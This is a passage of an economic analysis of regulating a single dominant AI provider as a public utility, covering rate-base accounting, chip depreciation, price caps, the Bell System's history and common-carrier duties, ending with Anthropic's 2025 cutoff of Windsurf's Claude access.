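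Past research raises a similar problem. Before 1923 Hope treated the cost of drilling wells as an ordinary expense, but it later asked to include $12.6 million of that spending in its rate base. The commission refused because customers would have paid twice. The Court did not rule on the drilling costs separately, since it found the overall result reasonable. AI labs also count most research as an expense when they do it. But if a lab lost money for years, its investors paid for part of that research, so they would have a better claim than Hope did.

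Regulated prices also would not necessarily be lower than today's. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so prices that covered all its expenses and paid a return on capital would have been higher. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and competition holds their profits to about 1 percent of revenue. If that happened, a price commission would have little room to lower prices.

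### Writing off chips and models

Depreciation determines which years' customers pay for an asset. A water main may last for many decades, so misjudging its life by a few years hardly matters. AI chips become obsolete much faster, and nobody knows exactly how fast.

If a provider owns $10 billion of chips and is allowed a 10 percent return on the part not yet written off, writing the chips off over three years instead of five raises annual depreciation from $2 billion to $3.3 billion. The higher charge adds $1.3 billion a year to bills for three years, but customers pay less in total because the return shrinks sooner.

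| Year | Customers pay, three-year write-off ($ billion) | Customers pay, five-year write-off ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.33 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Total | 12.00 | 13.00 |

If the commission depreciates the chips over three years and they last five, early customers pay for equipment that later customers use almost free. If it depreciates them over five years and they are useless after three, $4 billion of their cost remains on the books. Either customers pay that amount and get nothing from those chips, or shareholders lose money they were told they could recover.

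When new chips do the same work for half the cost, a commission may also be tempted to set prices as if the provider owned only new chips. Jamison warns that such prices could attract money for the next purchase but fail to repay investors for the last one, which would be unfair to them. If a commission did this once, investors would demand a higher return afterwards.

Trained models are even harder to account for. A lab may replace its best model within months, and much of its research never leads to a product. If the commission treats research as an operating expense, customers pay for it immediately and the provider earns no return on it. If it treats research as an investment, the provider earns a return, but the commission must guess how long the knowledge will stay useful and decide how to treat failed experiments. Gas regulation offers a precedent, since the commission in *Hope* allowed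 $600,000 a year for exploration and development. But a commission can check whether a company drilled a well much more easily than it can judge whether a failed training method was worth trying.

### Why a regulated firm may overbuild

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that this kind of regulation can reward a firm for using too much capital. Commissions usually pass operating expenses on to customers without any markup, as American Affairs explains, so the firm earns its profit on the rate base. If s is the allowed return and k is what capital really costs the firm, its profit beyond that cost is

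(s − k) × B

If the regulator allows a return of 10 percent and the firm's cost of capital is 8 percent, each extra $1 billion in the rate base earns the firm $100 million a year. Of this, $80 million covers the return that lenders and shareholders require, and the remaining $20 million is extra profit for shareholders.

Suppose an AI provider needs more capacity. It could hire engineers for $150 million a year to make its software run faster on the chips it has. Or it could buy $1 billion of new chips, which would cost customers $300 million in the first year, counting depreciation over five years and the 10 percent return. The engineers are cheaper, but they add nothing to profit, while the chips add $20 million. Buying the chips can be wasteful even if they are all in use, because better software would have made their work unnecessary.

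The firm's incentive to overbuild depends on the gap between its allowed return and its cost of capital. When the two are equal, the firm gains nothing by overbuilding, and when the allowed return is lower, it does better by investing too little. The firm also has some reason to cut costs between rate cases, because its prices stay fixed and it keeps the savings until the next case.

Early tests found the effect in the electricity industry. Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, compared power plants and reported strong confirmation. Petersen (1975), in *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects*, found that as the allowed return fell towards the cost of capital, costs and capital's share of them both rose. This fits the theory, because a firm with a smaller but still positive margin needs more capital to make the same profit. But later reviewers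 thought the evidence as a whole was weak.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis provide the best recent evidence on how allowed returns affect utilities' investment. In their preferred estimate, raising the gap between a utility's allowed return on equity and its actual cost of equity by one percentage point increased its capital by 3 to 4 percent. They mostly compare the same utility at different times, so other changes over time could explain part of the increase. They estimate that excessive returns cost American consumers about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion. Most of this came from overpaying for capital that utilities would have had anyway, and relatively little from overbuilding.

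A commission should probably focus more on setting the right rate of return. Utilities have an advantage because they usually decide when to bring a rate case. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities waited longer when their existing return was generous, and that approved returns responded faster to rises in interest rates than to falls. Commissions also tended to round returns to whole numbers, although a fraction of a percentage point can be worth millions of dollars. A fixed timetable for rate cases, or a formula that adjusts the return automatically when bond yields change, would reduce the utilities' advantage.

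AI labs rent much of their computing power. Rent is an operating expense and earns no return, while a data centre that the provider owns would go into the rate base and earn one. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company already plans to set up its own data centres. Regulation would give a provider an extra reason to own them, even where renting was cheaper.

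### Who pays for long computing contracts

Most of Anthropic's computing commitments run for years, and it signed them before it knew how much computing its customers would want. Its early November 2026 filing listed about $895 billion in commitments, which left out another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). An amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due by 2045. Some contracts require payment even for unused capacity, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the amount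 subject to conditions or termination rights at $213.8 billion.

Customers have promised far less in return. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for slow growth, around the tenth percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints.

Having too little capacity is also expensive. Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing it bought at short notice in the third quarter, which took it from an operating profit of $974 million the previous quarter to an operating loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

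Anthropic's shareholders and lenders now bear most of both risks, but ordinary utility regulation would move much of the risk to customers. If the commission accepted the contracts as prudent, the payments would become part of E, and customers would owe them whether or not they used the capacity. If sales fell by 20 percent, the price would have to rise by 25 percent to collect the same amount. With no competitor to switch to, customers could only use less, which would push the price up again.

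The commission could instead reject some of the contracts as imprudent and make shareholders pay. It would first have to decide whether to judge managers by what they knew when they signed or by how well they reacted later, and Jamison notes that regulators have taken both views. The bigger difficulty is that the only supplier could go bankrupt if it were not allowed to pass a very large bill on to customers. If the commission cannot risk this, its threat to reject contracts is weak, and managers who know that have less reason to be careful.

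A better arrangement might put the risk on the customers who ask for the capacity. Gas pipeline companies hold an open season, in which customers make binding promises to pay before the company decides how large a pipe to build. American Affairs recommends the same procedure for connecting data centres to the power grid, so that households do not pay for growth they did not cause. An AI provider could likewise expand only as far as large customers would commit. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by offering discounts on multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Small customers and new businesses could not easily sign such contracts, so the provider would still have to forecast their demand.

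### Price caps

In 1983 the British government was preparing to sell British Telecom, the national telephone company, and asked the economist Stephen Littlechild how to control its prices. He wanted to avoid American-style rate cases, which he thought weakened the incentive to be efficient. He proposed capping price increases at RPI − X, where RPI is inflation measured by the retail price index and X is a percentage that the regulator sets for several years. The first X was 3, so if inflation was 5 percent, the average price of the services under the cap could rise by up to 2 percent.

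A company under such a cap keeps every pound it saves until the next review, and it gains nothing by padding its costs or capital. At the review, the regulator looks at costs again and sets a new X, which passes some of the savings on to customers. British regulators raised British Telecom's X several times over the following decade, to 7.5 by 1993. The reviews bring back part of the old problem, because a company that expects the regulator to study its costs next year has less reason to cut them this year.

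The yearly price cut that the regulator requires, X, is hard to choose when costs fall as quickly as they do in AI. Suppose a unit of service costs $1 and the regulator orders the price to fall by 30 percent a year for three years. If costs halve every year, the final price is 34 cents and the cost is 12.5 cents, so almost two-thirds of the price is profit. If the regulator expects costs to halve every year and they fall by only 30 percent, the final price is 12.5 cents and the cost is 34 cents, and the provider goes bankrupt. Yearly reviews would limit such mistakes but would also remove most of the provider's reward for cutting costs.

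Another weakness of price caps is that a company can save money by letting its service get worse. British Telecom stopped publishing its figures on service quality after privatisation and resumed only in 1987, after public complaints about faults, repairs and broken payphones. Regulators later attached quality standards and compensation payments to many caps.

An AI provider would have more ways to lower the quality of its service than a telephone company. It could send some questions to a smaller model or use less computing on each answer, and customers would find a slightly worse legal summary harder to notice than a broken telephone. The regulator would need to test the service regularly with tasks the provider had not seen, so that it could not prepare for them.

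### What the customer is buying

A price cap also needs a unit. Water companies charge by the cubic metre, and AI companies mostly charge by the token. But models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, especially when they reason at length before they answer. An old model might be priced at $10 per million tokens and use 200,000 for a tax calculation, which costs $2. If its replacement is priced at $8 but uses 500,000, the calculation costs $4. The price per token has fallen by a fifth, but the price of the work has doubled. The provider could also raise the bill without changing the listed price by changing how it divides text into tokens.

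Charging by the task would fix this but create other problems. Because some answers are wrong, a lower price per try can mean a higher cost per success. A model priced at $2 a try that succeeds half the time costs $4 per success on average, while one priced at $3 that succeeds nine times in ten costs about $3.33. Tasks also vary too much for a simple list of prices.

The regulator might do better to cap what customers pay for a basket of typical jobs completed to a fixed standard of accuracy, similar to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. The provider could still bill by the token. But the basket would need frequent revision, because customers soon ask for work that no earlier model could do, and such work has no previous price for comparison.

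### Flat-rate and free service

Kahn reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many individuals pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, and either arrangement could become harder to defend under a rule that prices must reflect costs.

Suppose that 90 people each use $4 of computing a month and ten people, who leave AI agents running all day, each use $100. A flat monthly fee of $13.60 per person would cover the total. Light users would pay more than three times the cost of their computing, and heavy users about a seventh of theirs. In a competitive market, another company could attract the light users with a cheaper plan. A single provider would not face that pressure, so the flat fee could last, with light users subsidizing heavy ones, unless the commission objected.

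American telephone regulation suggests that commissions don't always object to flat fees for unlimited use. For decades, many households paid such a fee for local calls, because people liked predictable bills and commissions wanted basic service to be cheap. Business and long-distance customers covered part of the cost.

A common compromise is a two-part price, with a fixed charge for the costs that do not depend on use and a low price for each unit. If 100 million customers share $10 billion of annual research costs, each pays $100 a year plus the cost of running the model. The low unit price avoids the waste caused by the waterworks' price of $1.40, which discourages people from using a service that costs little to provide. But an equal fixed charge is hardest on people who are poor or use the service only occasionally.

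Free service would be less likely to last under a monopoly. Companies offer it now partly to win customers from each other and to find people who will later pay. A monopolist has less need to do either, although advertising might give it another reason to offer free service. Otherwise, free service would probably continue only if the commission required it and let the provider recover the cost from paying customers.

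### Costs that only the firm knows

All these methods assume that the commission can find out what the service costs. The firm knows its costs better than the commission does, and has good reason to exaggerate them. In 1982 the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out the best that a regulator can do in this position.

Leaving fixed costs aside, suppose a unit of service costs the firm either $4 or $6, and only the firm knows which. If the regulator sets the price at whatever cost the firm reports, a firm with a cost of $4 will report $6. Customers buy 10 million units at that price, so the firm earns $20 million by lying. The regulator can get an honest report by promising the firm a $20 million bonus if it reports $4, which customers pay through a fixed charge.

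The bonus can be smaller if lying becomes less profitable. The regulator could make any firm that reports a cost of $6 charge $7 and return the extra dollar to customers in equal rebates. If sales then fall to 9 million units, lying earns the firm only $18 million, so the bonus for honesty can fall to $18 million too. But if the cost really is $6, customers buy less than they should. The regulator has to weigh that loss against the savings from a smaller bonus. The low-cost firm keeps some profit unless the regulator is willing to stop dealing with a high-cost firm altogether.

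Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended this reasoning to firms whose accounts the regulator can see. Accounts show what a firm spent but not whether harder work would have reduced that spending. Laffont and Tirole showed that a regulator can do better by offering a choice of contracts. For example, the regulator could offer either a fixed $10 billion for a year's service or repayment of whatever the service costs. Managers who know they can provide the service for $8 billion take the fixed sum, work hard and keep $2 billion. Those who expect to spend $11 billion choose repayment and have little reason to economise. Practical contracts often fall between these extremes and divide any savings between the firm and its customers.

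The gap in knowledge between the commission and the provider would be especially wide in AI. The provider's running costs depend on engineering that it keeps secret, and its researchers know best how much cheaper the next model will be. The same chips may train a new model at night and serve customers by day, so somebody has to divide their cost between the two. If the provider also sells applications in competition with other firms, it could assign too much of that cost to the regulated service and sell its applications cheaply. Jamison lists this kind of cost shifting as a disadvantage of rate-of-return regulation. Full access to the provider's records would help the commission detect it, but the commission still would not know how efficient the provider could have been.

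### Comparing firms

Regulators can learn more when they have several similar firms to compare. Andrei Shleifer proposed in 1985 that a regulator should base each firm's price on the costs of the others, a method he called yardstick competition. With N firms, the price for firm i is

pᵢ = (sum of the other firms' unit costs) ÷ (N − 1)

If three water companies in different towns have costs of $1.30, $1.40 and $1.50 per cubic metre, the first may charge $1.45, the average of the other two. It keeps the 15-cent difference, and would keep more if it cut its costs. Exaggerating its costs would not help, since its own figures don't affect its price. The method works best when the firms face similar conditions, or when the regulator can adjust for the differences, and it fails if the firms agree to inflate their costs.

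The water regulator for England and Wales compares companies in this way, and under British merger law, reviews of mergers between water companies consider the harm to these comparisons. American commissions also look at the returns that neighbouring commissions allow, though Dunkle Werner and Jarvis observe that returns adjust very slowly when every commission looks at the others.

With a single AI provider, the formula would have no other firms' costs to average. If the monopoly covered only one country, the regulator could use the costs of providers abroad. Independent engineers could also measure what it costs to run open-weight models on standard chips, which would give a rough check on the cost of older abilities but not the newest ones. The regulator might also have separate companies run copies of the provider's model in different regions and compare their costs. None of these comparisons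 would show whether the provider was spending too much on research, which is the largest cost and the one where waste is easiest to hide.

Economists also use comparisons to test whether price regulation works. In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices between 1912 and 1937 in American states with and without utility commissions, allowing for differences in income, city population, fuel prices and the use of water power. They concluded that regulation had no detectable effect on prices. Many economists took this as evidence that commissions achieved little.

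The study's conclusion was too strong. Sam Peltzman and other economists later pointed out that it had understated the effect in its own estimates. The corrected figures suggested that regulation did lower prices, but they were too imprecise to rule out chance. The study was also partly comparing one kind of price control with another, because cities in states without commissions often controlled electricity prices through their contracts with the company.

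Stigler and Friedland could compare many states and companies, which let others find and correct the mistake. If one AI provider served the whole world under one regulator, researchers could only compare its prices before and after regulation began. With costs falling as fast as they have in AI, prices would probably drop either way, and the regulator could take credit for a decline it hadn't caused.

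## Innovation under a protected monopoly: the Bell System

The American telephone industry offers a better before-and-after comparison than most. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, dominated the industry with the government's consent for about seventy years, until the government broke the system up in 1984. Economists have measured how invention changed after the breakup and after a 1956 settlement that made Bell share its patents.

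### From competition to protection

Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies entered the market. By 1907 they had about half of the country's 6 million telephones. Many towns had two networks that did not connect, so a shop that wanted calls from everyone had to pay for two telephones.

Theodore Vail returned to run AT&T that year and soon adopted the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service." He used "universal service" mainly to mean that every telephone should be able to reach every other. He bought independent companies and expanded research. He also welcomed regulation, partly as a defence against antitrust suits.

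In December 1913 an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general to settle the government's complaints. In the letter, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines, and to stop buying competitors without federal approval. The commitment solved the problem of the two telephones but did little to restore competition. Bell and the independents mostly settled into separate territories, and in 1921 Congress made telephone mergers easier. The monopoly was already in place before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) existed.

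*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that by the 1970s Bell had more than 85 percent of local service and 82 percent of the market for telephone equipment. It employed a million people. By then, universal service had come to mean a telephone in every home, and Bell and its regulators nearly achieved it. About 37 percent of American households had a telephone in 1940 and about 93 percent in 1980, though rising incomes explain part of the growth.

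### Who paid for Bell Labs

AT&T opened Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) credits Bell Labs researchers with the transistor, the solar cell, the laser, information theory, cellular telephone technology and the Unix operating system. In 1950 Bell Labs employed about 1 percent of all American scientists and engineers.

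Telephone customers paid for much of this through their bills. Bolter and McConnaughey, who reviewed the industry a few years after the break-up, explain that the local companies and the long-distance division paid the Labs for basic research and systems engineering. The local companies alone paid $464.5 million in 1982. Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing subsidiary, paid for the design of particular products. This design work made up 60 percent of the Labs' budget in 1979.

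Monopoly made basic research a reasonable investment for Bell. Nobody in 1925 knew which branch of physics or chemistry would improve the telephone, and if a small company had funded research in all of them, its rivals would have used most of the results. Bell made up nearly the whole industry, so it could expect to use a discovery itself, even twenty years later. It also had little to gain by cutting research, because regulators would eventually have made it pass the savings on to customers.

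But a monopolist has less reason to sell what it invents, as the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from an old service, and a new service that replaces it would earn $12 million. The company would gain only $2 million a year by introducing it, while a newcomer would gain the full $12 million. If launching the service costs the equivalent of $5 million a year, only the newcomer will launch it.

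Bell's treatment of the answering machine fits this pattern. Clarence Hickman built one at Bell Labs in 1934. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer, AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that people would make fewer calls if they thought someone might record their conversations.

Bolter and McConnaughey describe other delays. Independent companies sold telephones in colours other than black in 1926, and Bell followed in 1955. Banks and manufacturers built private data networks in the 1960s and 1970s because the telephone industry was slow to offer what they needed. Bell introduced push-button dialling mainly to improve its own operations, with little thought for the new services it made possible. Regulators also caused some delays. Cellular telephones, for instance, could not go on sale until the FCC allotted them radio frequencies.

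### Free patents, closed market

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, arguing that Bell had shut other manufacturers out of the equipment market. The Defense Department, which depended on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the breakup. The January 1956 settlement, a consent decree, left Bell intact but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents without charge and barred it from any business outside telecommunications.

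Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether Bell's patents had been holding back other inventors. A new patent must cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so they counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared about 4,500 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and technical fields with as many citations before 1949. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. Citations to Bell's patents then rose by 17 percent relative to the others from 1955 to 1960.

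Small, young companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase. Four large companies that already had patent agreements with Bell did not cite its patents more often than before, which suggests that free licensing caused the rise. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore believed that the lawsuit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry to "really get started," because it led Bell to license the transistor widely.

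Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Other manufacturers could now copy Bell's equipment for free, but they had hardly anyone to sell it to because Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) confirm that the gain was lasting but limited to other industries. If a commission made a single AI provider share its methods, drug companies and carmakers might similarly benefit while rival AI labs still could not reach customers.

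### Attaching a device to the network

Bell's published terms of service also prohibited customers from attaching anything to their telephones that the telephone company had not supplied. The rule even covered the Hush-a-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear a call, though it had no electrical connection to the network. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and the commission sided with AT&T in 1955, accepting that the cup made voices harder to understand. A federal appeals court overruled the commission in 1956, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental."

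AT&T read the ruling narrowly. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a cradle called the Carterfone that held a telephone handset against a two-way radio, so a caller could talk to someone on a ranch or an oilfield. AT&T told customers the device was forbidden. In 1968 the FCC struck down the whole ban on outside devices, although telephone companies could still set technical standards to protect the network. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it before they connected other companies' equipment. In the later 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with a public standard and a standard jack.

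In *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, Lawrence reports that the number of firms in the telephone equipment industry nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. Lawrence was policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, which had brought the cases against Bell. The new rules let other companies develop devices such as the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem, and sell them to millions of people. Lawrence overstates the rules' effect when he credits them with the inventions themselves, since Bell Labs had an answering machine in 1934 and Bell offered data service over telephone lines in 1958.

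Competition in long distance began in a similar way. In 1969 the FCC allowed a small company, MCI, to carry business calls between Chicago and St. Louis by microwave radio, which needed towers but no wires. AT&T objected that newcomers would take the most profitable routes and leave it with the expensive ones. The objection had some merit, because long-distance prices helped pay for cheap local service. But MCI needed Bell's local wires to reach its customers and complained that Bell was obstructing the connections.

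### The break-up

These complaints led the Justice Department to sue again in 1974. William Baxter, who took over the case in 1981 as head of the antitrust division, believed that regulation gave Bell a reason to exclude rivals. Commissions limited what Bell could earn from local service, but it could earn more elsewhere by steering local customers to its own long-distance service and buying its own equipment. If Western Electric overcharged the local companies, those companies could try to recover the excess through their regulated prices.

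In January 1982, AT&T agreed to a settlement under which it gave up its local companies and kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The local companies became seven independent regional companies in 1984. These remained regulated local monopolies, had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their customers, and could not manufacture equipment.

The equipment market opened quickly. Lawrence notes that Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. According to *Regulation and Telecommunications Trade*, imports had grown sixfold by 1992, to 30.5 percent of the American market. The Federal Trade Commission put AT&T's share of long-distance revenue at 95 percent in 1982, 80 percent in 1987 and about 60 percent in the early 1990s.

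To measure the effect on invention, Watzinger and Schnitzer identified 232 narrow technical fields in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974. They compared the number of patents by inventors living in the United States in these fields with the number in closely related fields where Bell had been less active. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends until the settlement and diverged afterward.

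| What they measured | Change after the settlement |
|---|---|
| All patents in Bell's fields | up 19% |
| Patents in Bell's fields by other companies | up 21% |
| Variety of technical approaches in Bell's fields | up 7% |
| Patents by AT&T and the regional companies | down 24% |
| Their most heavily cited patents | up 37% |

The first estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 31 percent. Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention, because companies facing competition may patent a larger share of their ideas to protect themselves. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore also checked research spending. At telecommunications companies outside the Bell System, it rose from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent after 1982, a larger increase than in similar industries.

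The evidence on Bell itself is weaker. Watzinger and Schnitzer had no second Bell System for comparison, so they constructed one by combining the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. Bell's successors patented less than this comparison predicted, but it cannot show how Bell Labs would have fared under a continued monopoly. The data also end in 1990, six years before AT&T gave up most of the Labs. Later owners cut staff, and by 2008 the Labs had largely abandoned basic physics. A break-up could therefore bring a country many useful products within a decade but prevent discoveries that would have mattered thirty years later.

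In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), the two economists warn that a break-up can be enormously expensive and should be a last resort, so they do not treat their findings as a general case for breaking up large companies. Bell was broken up only after sixty years of milder measures. The local wires also remained hard to duplicate, and McNish thinks the deregulation of the 1990s confirmed that some assets are natural monopolies.

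### What slower progress would cost

Goldstein and Salib argue that even if AI were a natural monopoly, regulating it as a utility would do far more harm by reducing innovation than good by avoiding duplicated research.

They rely partly on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model of growth, a successful inventor earns monopoly profits until someone invents something better. In simplified form, an invention is worth

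V = π ÷ (r + λ)

where π is the yearly profit, r is the interest rate and λ is how many times a year, on average, someone overtakes the leader. If the profit is $10 billion a year, the interest rate is 10 percent and the leader changes every two years, the invention is worth about $16.7 billion. If the leader changes twice a year, it is worth only $4.8 billion, and a lab would not spend $5 billion to develop it. Price control can have the same effect, because a rate case that passes the gains on to customers ends the extra profit much as a better rival would.

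Goldstein and Salib conclude that innovation is fastest when companies have some market power but not too much. That conclusion comes more directly from a 2005 paper by Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues. Goldstein and Salib think the AI market may be close to this point, since the leading labs can charge high prices for new abilities, but only until cheaper models catch up. Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model also suggests that barring newcomers would do more harm than controlling prices. In the model's basic form, established firms do no research, for the reason Arrow gave, and newcomers make every advance.

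They also argue that nobody can predict which research will succeed. Leading scientists disagree about how to improve AI, so many companies need to make large bets, most of which will fail. A regulated monopolist would make fewer bets, and a commission would have to approve their cost. In 2017 Google looked like the obvious future monopolist. It had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had plenty of money and computers, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. The wider variety of telecommunications patents after the break-up supports this argument.

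Whether the lost innovation outweighs the savings depends on how much a monopoly slows progress. As an example, a single provider might supply a year's AI services for $10 billion, while two competitors would together spend $15 billion. If costs halve every year under competition but fall by only 30 percent a year under monopoly, the competitors become cheaper during the second year. Bell's record suggests a smaller difference. If competition sped up progress by 19 percent, the same as the rise in patents, costs under monopoly would fall by about 44 percent a year and the competitors would become cheaper during the fourth year. Patents are a rough guide to progress, but even a modest slowdown would cancel the savings fairly soon in an industry where costs fall this fast.

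### Could regulated profits pay for AI research?

Bell Labs is the best evidence against Goldstein and Salib's prediction that utility regulation would be a disaster for AI. It belonged to a protected monopoly under price control, yet it produced the transistor and information theory, and its researchers could pursue questions that had no obvious commercial use. An AI provider with secure profits might likewise fund work that competing labs neglect because it takes too long to pay off.

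But research took only 2 to 3 percent of the Bell System's revenue between 1966 and 1982, according to Watzinger and colleagues, so a commission that excluded all of it from telephone rates could have cut bills by only a few percent. Anthropic spent more than a quarter of its revenue on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026. A commission under pressure to lower AI prices would be much more tempted to cut research, and customers might not notice the harm for years.

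### People who want slower progress

Some people would welcome a slowdown because they think advanced AI could threaten human survival and society needs time to reduce the danger. Goldstein and Salib are sympathetic but set this concern aside because they consider it separate from market power. It still affects their conclusion, because they treat slower progress as the main drawback of utility regulation, while someone who fears the next generation of models would see some of that slowdown as a benefit.

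Bell's history gives people who want slower progress in frontier AI little reason to rely on monopoly. Bell Labs kept making fundamental discoveries while the telephone company was slow to turn them into products. A single AI provider that behaved similarly could build very powerful models for its own use while customers waited for safe and useful applications. Rate-of-return regulation might even encourage it to build more data centres. A government that wanted slower progress at the frontier would have to limit the most dangerous research directly, regardless of the number of providers.

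### A network that produces its own content

Lawrence points out that telephone networks are "merely passive pipes" that carry what people say to each other, while an AI model produces the content itself. He still thinks a Carterfone rule could help AI. If a few firms controlled the best models, standard connections would let other companies build applications on them without accepting restrictive terms.

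Such a rule would probably protect less innovation in AI than it did in telephones. A fax machine needed only a line that carried sound reliably, so its makers could improve it without Bell's help. An AI application for lawyers depends on how well the underlying model reasons about law. The provider can make the application worse by changing the model, or unnecessary by adding the same feature to its own product. The provider would also have a better reason than Bell did to restrict what others build. Bell warned of damage to the network, a mostly technical problem that a standard plug could solve, but a standard interface can't stop an application from using a model to write malicious code.

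Lawrence also worries about the people whose writing and art AI developers use for training. Both people on a telephone call benefit, but a writer may get nothing when a model draws on her work. If too few people can earn a living from writing and art, people will produce less of both. A single provider could make this worse, because it would be almost the only buyer of new training material and could pay very little.

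Regulators would also have less time to correct their mistakes with AI than they had with telephones. The makers of the Hush-a-Phone, a cup-shaped telephone attachment, waited eight years for permission to sell it. Lawrence observes that telephone companies upgrade their network technology once or twice a decade, while OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years.

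## The duty to serve all customers on equal terms

American telephone customers had a right to service, on the same terms as other customers, well before the Carterfone case let them attach their own devices. This more basic right comes from common-carrier law, which governs businesses that offer to carry goods, passengers or messages for the public. Applied to a single AI provider, this law would limit the provider's power to cut off customers for competing with it or for holding unwelcome political views.

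### What a common carrier owes its customers

English courts have required innkeepers to accept travellers since at least the fourteenth century (Ramzanali and Rajan, *AI Neutrality*, 2026), and they came to apply much the same rule to carriers. A business takes on this duty by offering its service to the public. A haulage firm that works for one supermarket under a private contract has made no such offer, so it can refuse to serve other shops.

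The duty covers only the service that the carrier offers, so a bus company doesn't have to carry coal. A carrier may not refuse passengers because it dislikes their politics, but it may turn away customers who won't pay, cargo that is illegal or would damage its vehicles, and anyone when it has no room.

The Communications Act bans "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" but lets carriers treat customers differently for a good reason. For example, a carrier may discount a large shipment because it costs less per tonne to handle. A customer who complains must show that it asked for essentially the same service as someone else and got worse terms. The carrier then has to justify the difference.

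Winning business from a competitor is not enough to justify giving one customer better terms than another. In *Wight v. United States* (1897), a railway carried beer from Cincinnati to Pittsburgh for two dealers at the same rate, but carted one dealer's beer from the station to his warehouse for free. That dealer's warehouse had a siding on a competing railway, so he could easily have switched. The Supreme Court held that the free cartage was unlawful because both dealers had bought the same service.

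A telephone customer can complain to the FCC or sue in federal court, but can't do both over the same injury. The commission sends the complaint to the company, which must fix the problem or answer the complaint. If the dispute continues, the commission investigates. Customers of AI companies have no such procedure, and a provider can usually end a contract whenever the contract's terms allow.

### Windsurf

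Windsurf made a coding assistant, a program that writes and checks software by sending requests to an AI model. By April 2025 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, and Anthropic's Claude was one of the main models it offered. In early May, news reports said OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end the company's direct access to several Claude models.

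Windsurf responded publicly in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now credited to Cognition, which later bought the company. According to the statement, Anthropic was withdrawing nearly all of the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, although Windsurf had been willing to pay. Windsurf could still buy some access to Claude through other firms, but not enough at such short notice. It stopped offering Claude directly to free users, who could continue using it only by connecting their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of using Google's Gemini as a substitute.

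Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships." Two days after the notice, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told a conference, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The reasons are compatible, since a company short of computing power may not want to use it to serve a customer that is about to join a rival. Anthropic's own coding assistant, Claude Code, also competed with Windsurf.

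OpenAI's purchase then fell through, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. In July, Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other staff and license its technology. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought the rest. Two days after the press reported that sale, Windsurf announced that all its paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model. The timing suggests OpenAI's expected ownership mattered more than the shortage of capacity.

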